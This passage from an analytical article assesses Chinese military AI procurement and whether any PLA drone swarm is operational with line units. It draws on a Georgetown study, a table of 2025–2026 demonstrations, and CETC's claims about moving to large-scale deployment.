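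However, the sample leaves out much of the equipment most likely to act without a person. Probasco and colleagues largely excluded autonomous vehicles and robots, which they plan to cover in later work. They had no access to classified requests and found no requests for major weapons systems. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that documents analysed by Georgetown researchers cover subjects from drone swarms to autonomous decision-making systems, so the excluded material may well give a different impression.

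Most of the requests also had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the requests were for experiments and prototypes. A unit that asks for a system to control 80 aircraft may receive one that controls 20, or nothing usable.

### Whether any swarm is in service

In April 2025, the China Aerospace Studies Institute found that no Chinese swarm prototype was publicly known to be fully operational with line units, the ordinary formations that would fight a war. Several events since then might have changed that.

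| Date | What the PLA showed | Who had it | Was it a swarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Missile-gun system, laser and microwave weapon on parade | An army brigade and an air force brigade | No |
| January 2026 | One soldier in control of more than 200 drones | A military university | Yes |
| October 2026 | Interceptor drones in a live-fire drill | A brigade of the 75th Group Army | Not reported |

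The Gobi drill comes closest to showing an operational swarm of interceptors. A line brigade used drones that could intercept other drones alongside its other weapons. But if each interceptor had its own pilot, they would not be a swarm, and taking part in one drill does not show that they were fully operational.

CETC made a stronger claim in September 2026, when, according to Global Times, it said that China is speeding up the move from isolated experiments and small demonstrations to "systematic deployment and large-scale application". The firm considers swarms of identical drones mature and able to recover from losses and jamming on their own. It says that mixed swarms still have trouble under such conditions, and that even good swarms need to get better at spotting small targets against a cluttered background. A defending swarm would face that problem when small attackers flew low over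 a town.

CETC has an interest in describing the move to deployment as well advanced, yet even it says the move is still under way. The Star reported in November 2026 that brigades were still trying out counter-drone measures, which also suggests that units have not settled on their equipment. The April 2025 finding therefore seems to hold for swarms, but it does not extend to lasers, microwave weapons and missile-gun systems, which at least some brigades now use. The PLA could, however, have an operational swarm unit that it has chosen not to show.
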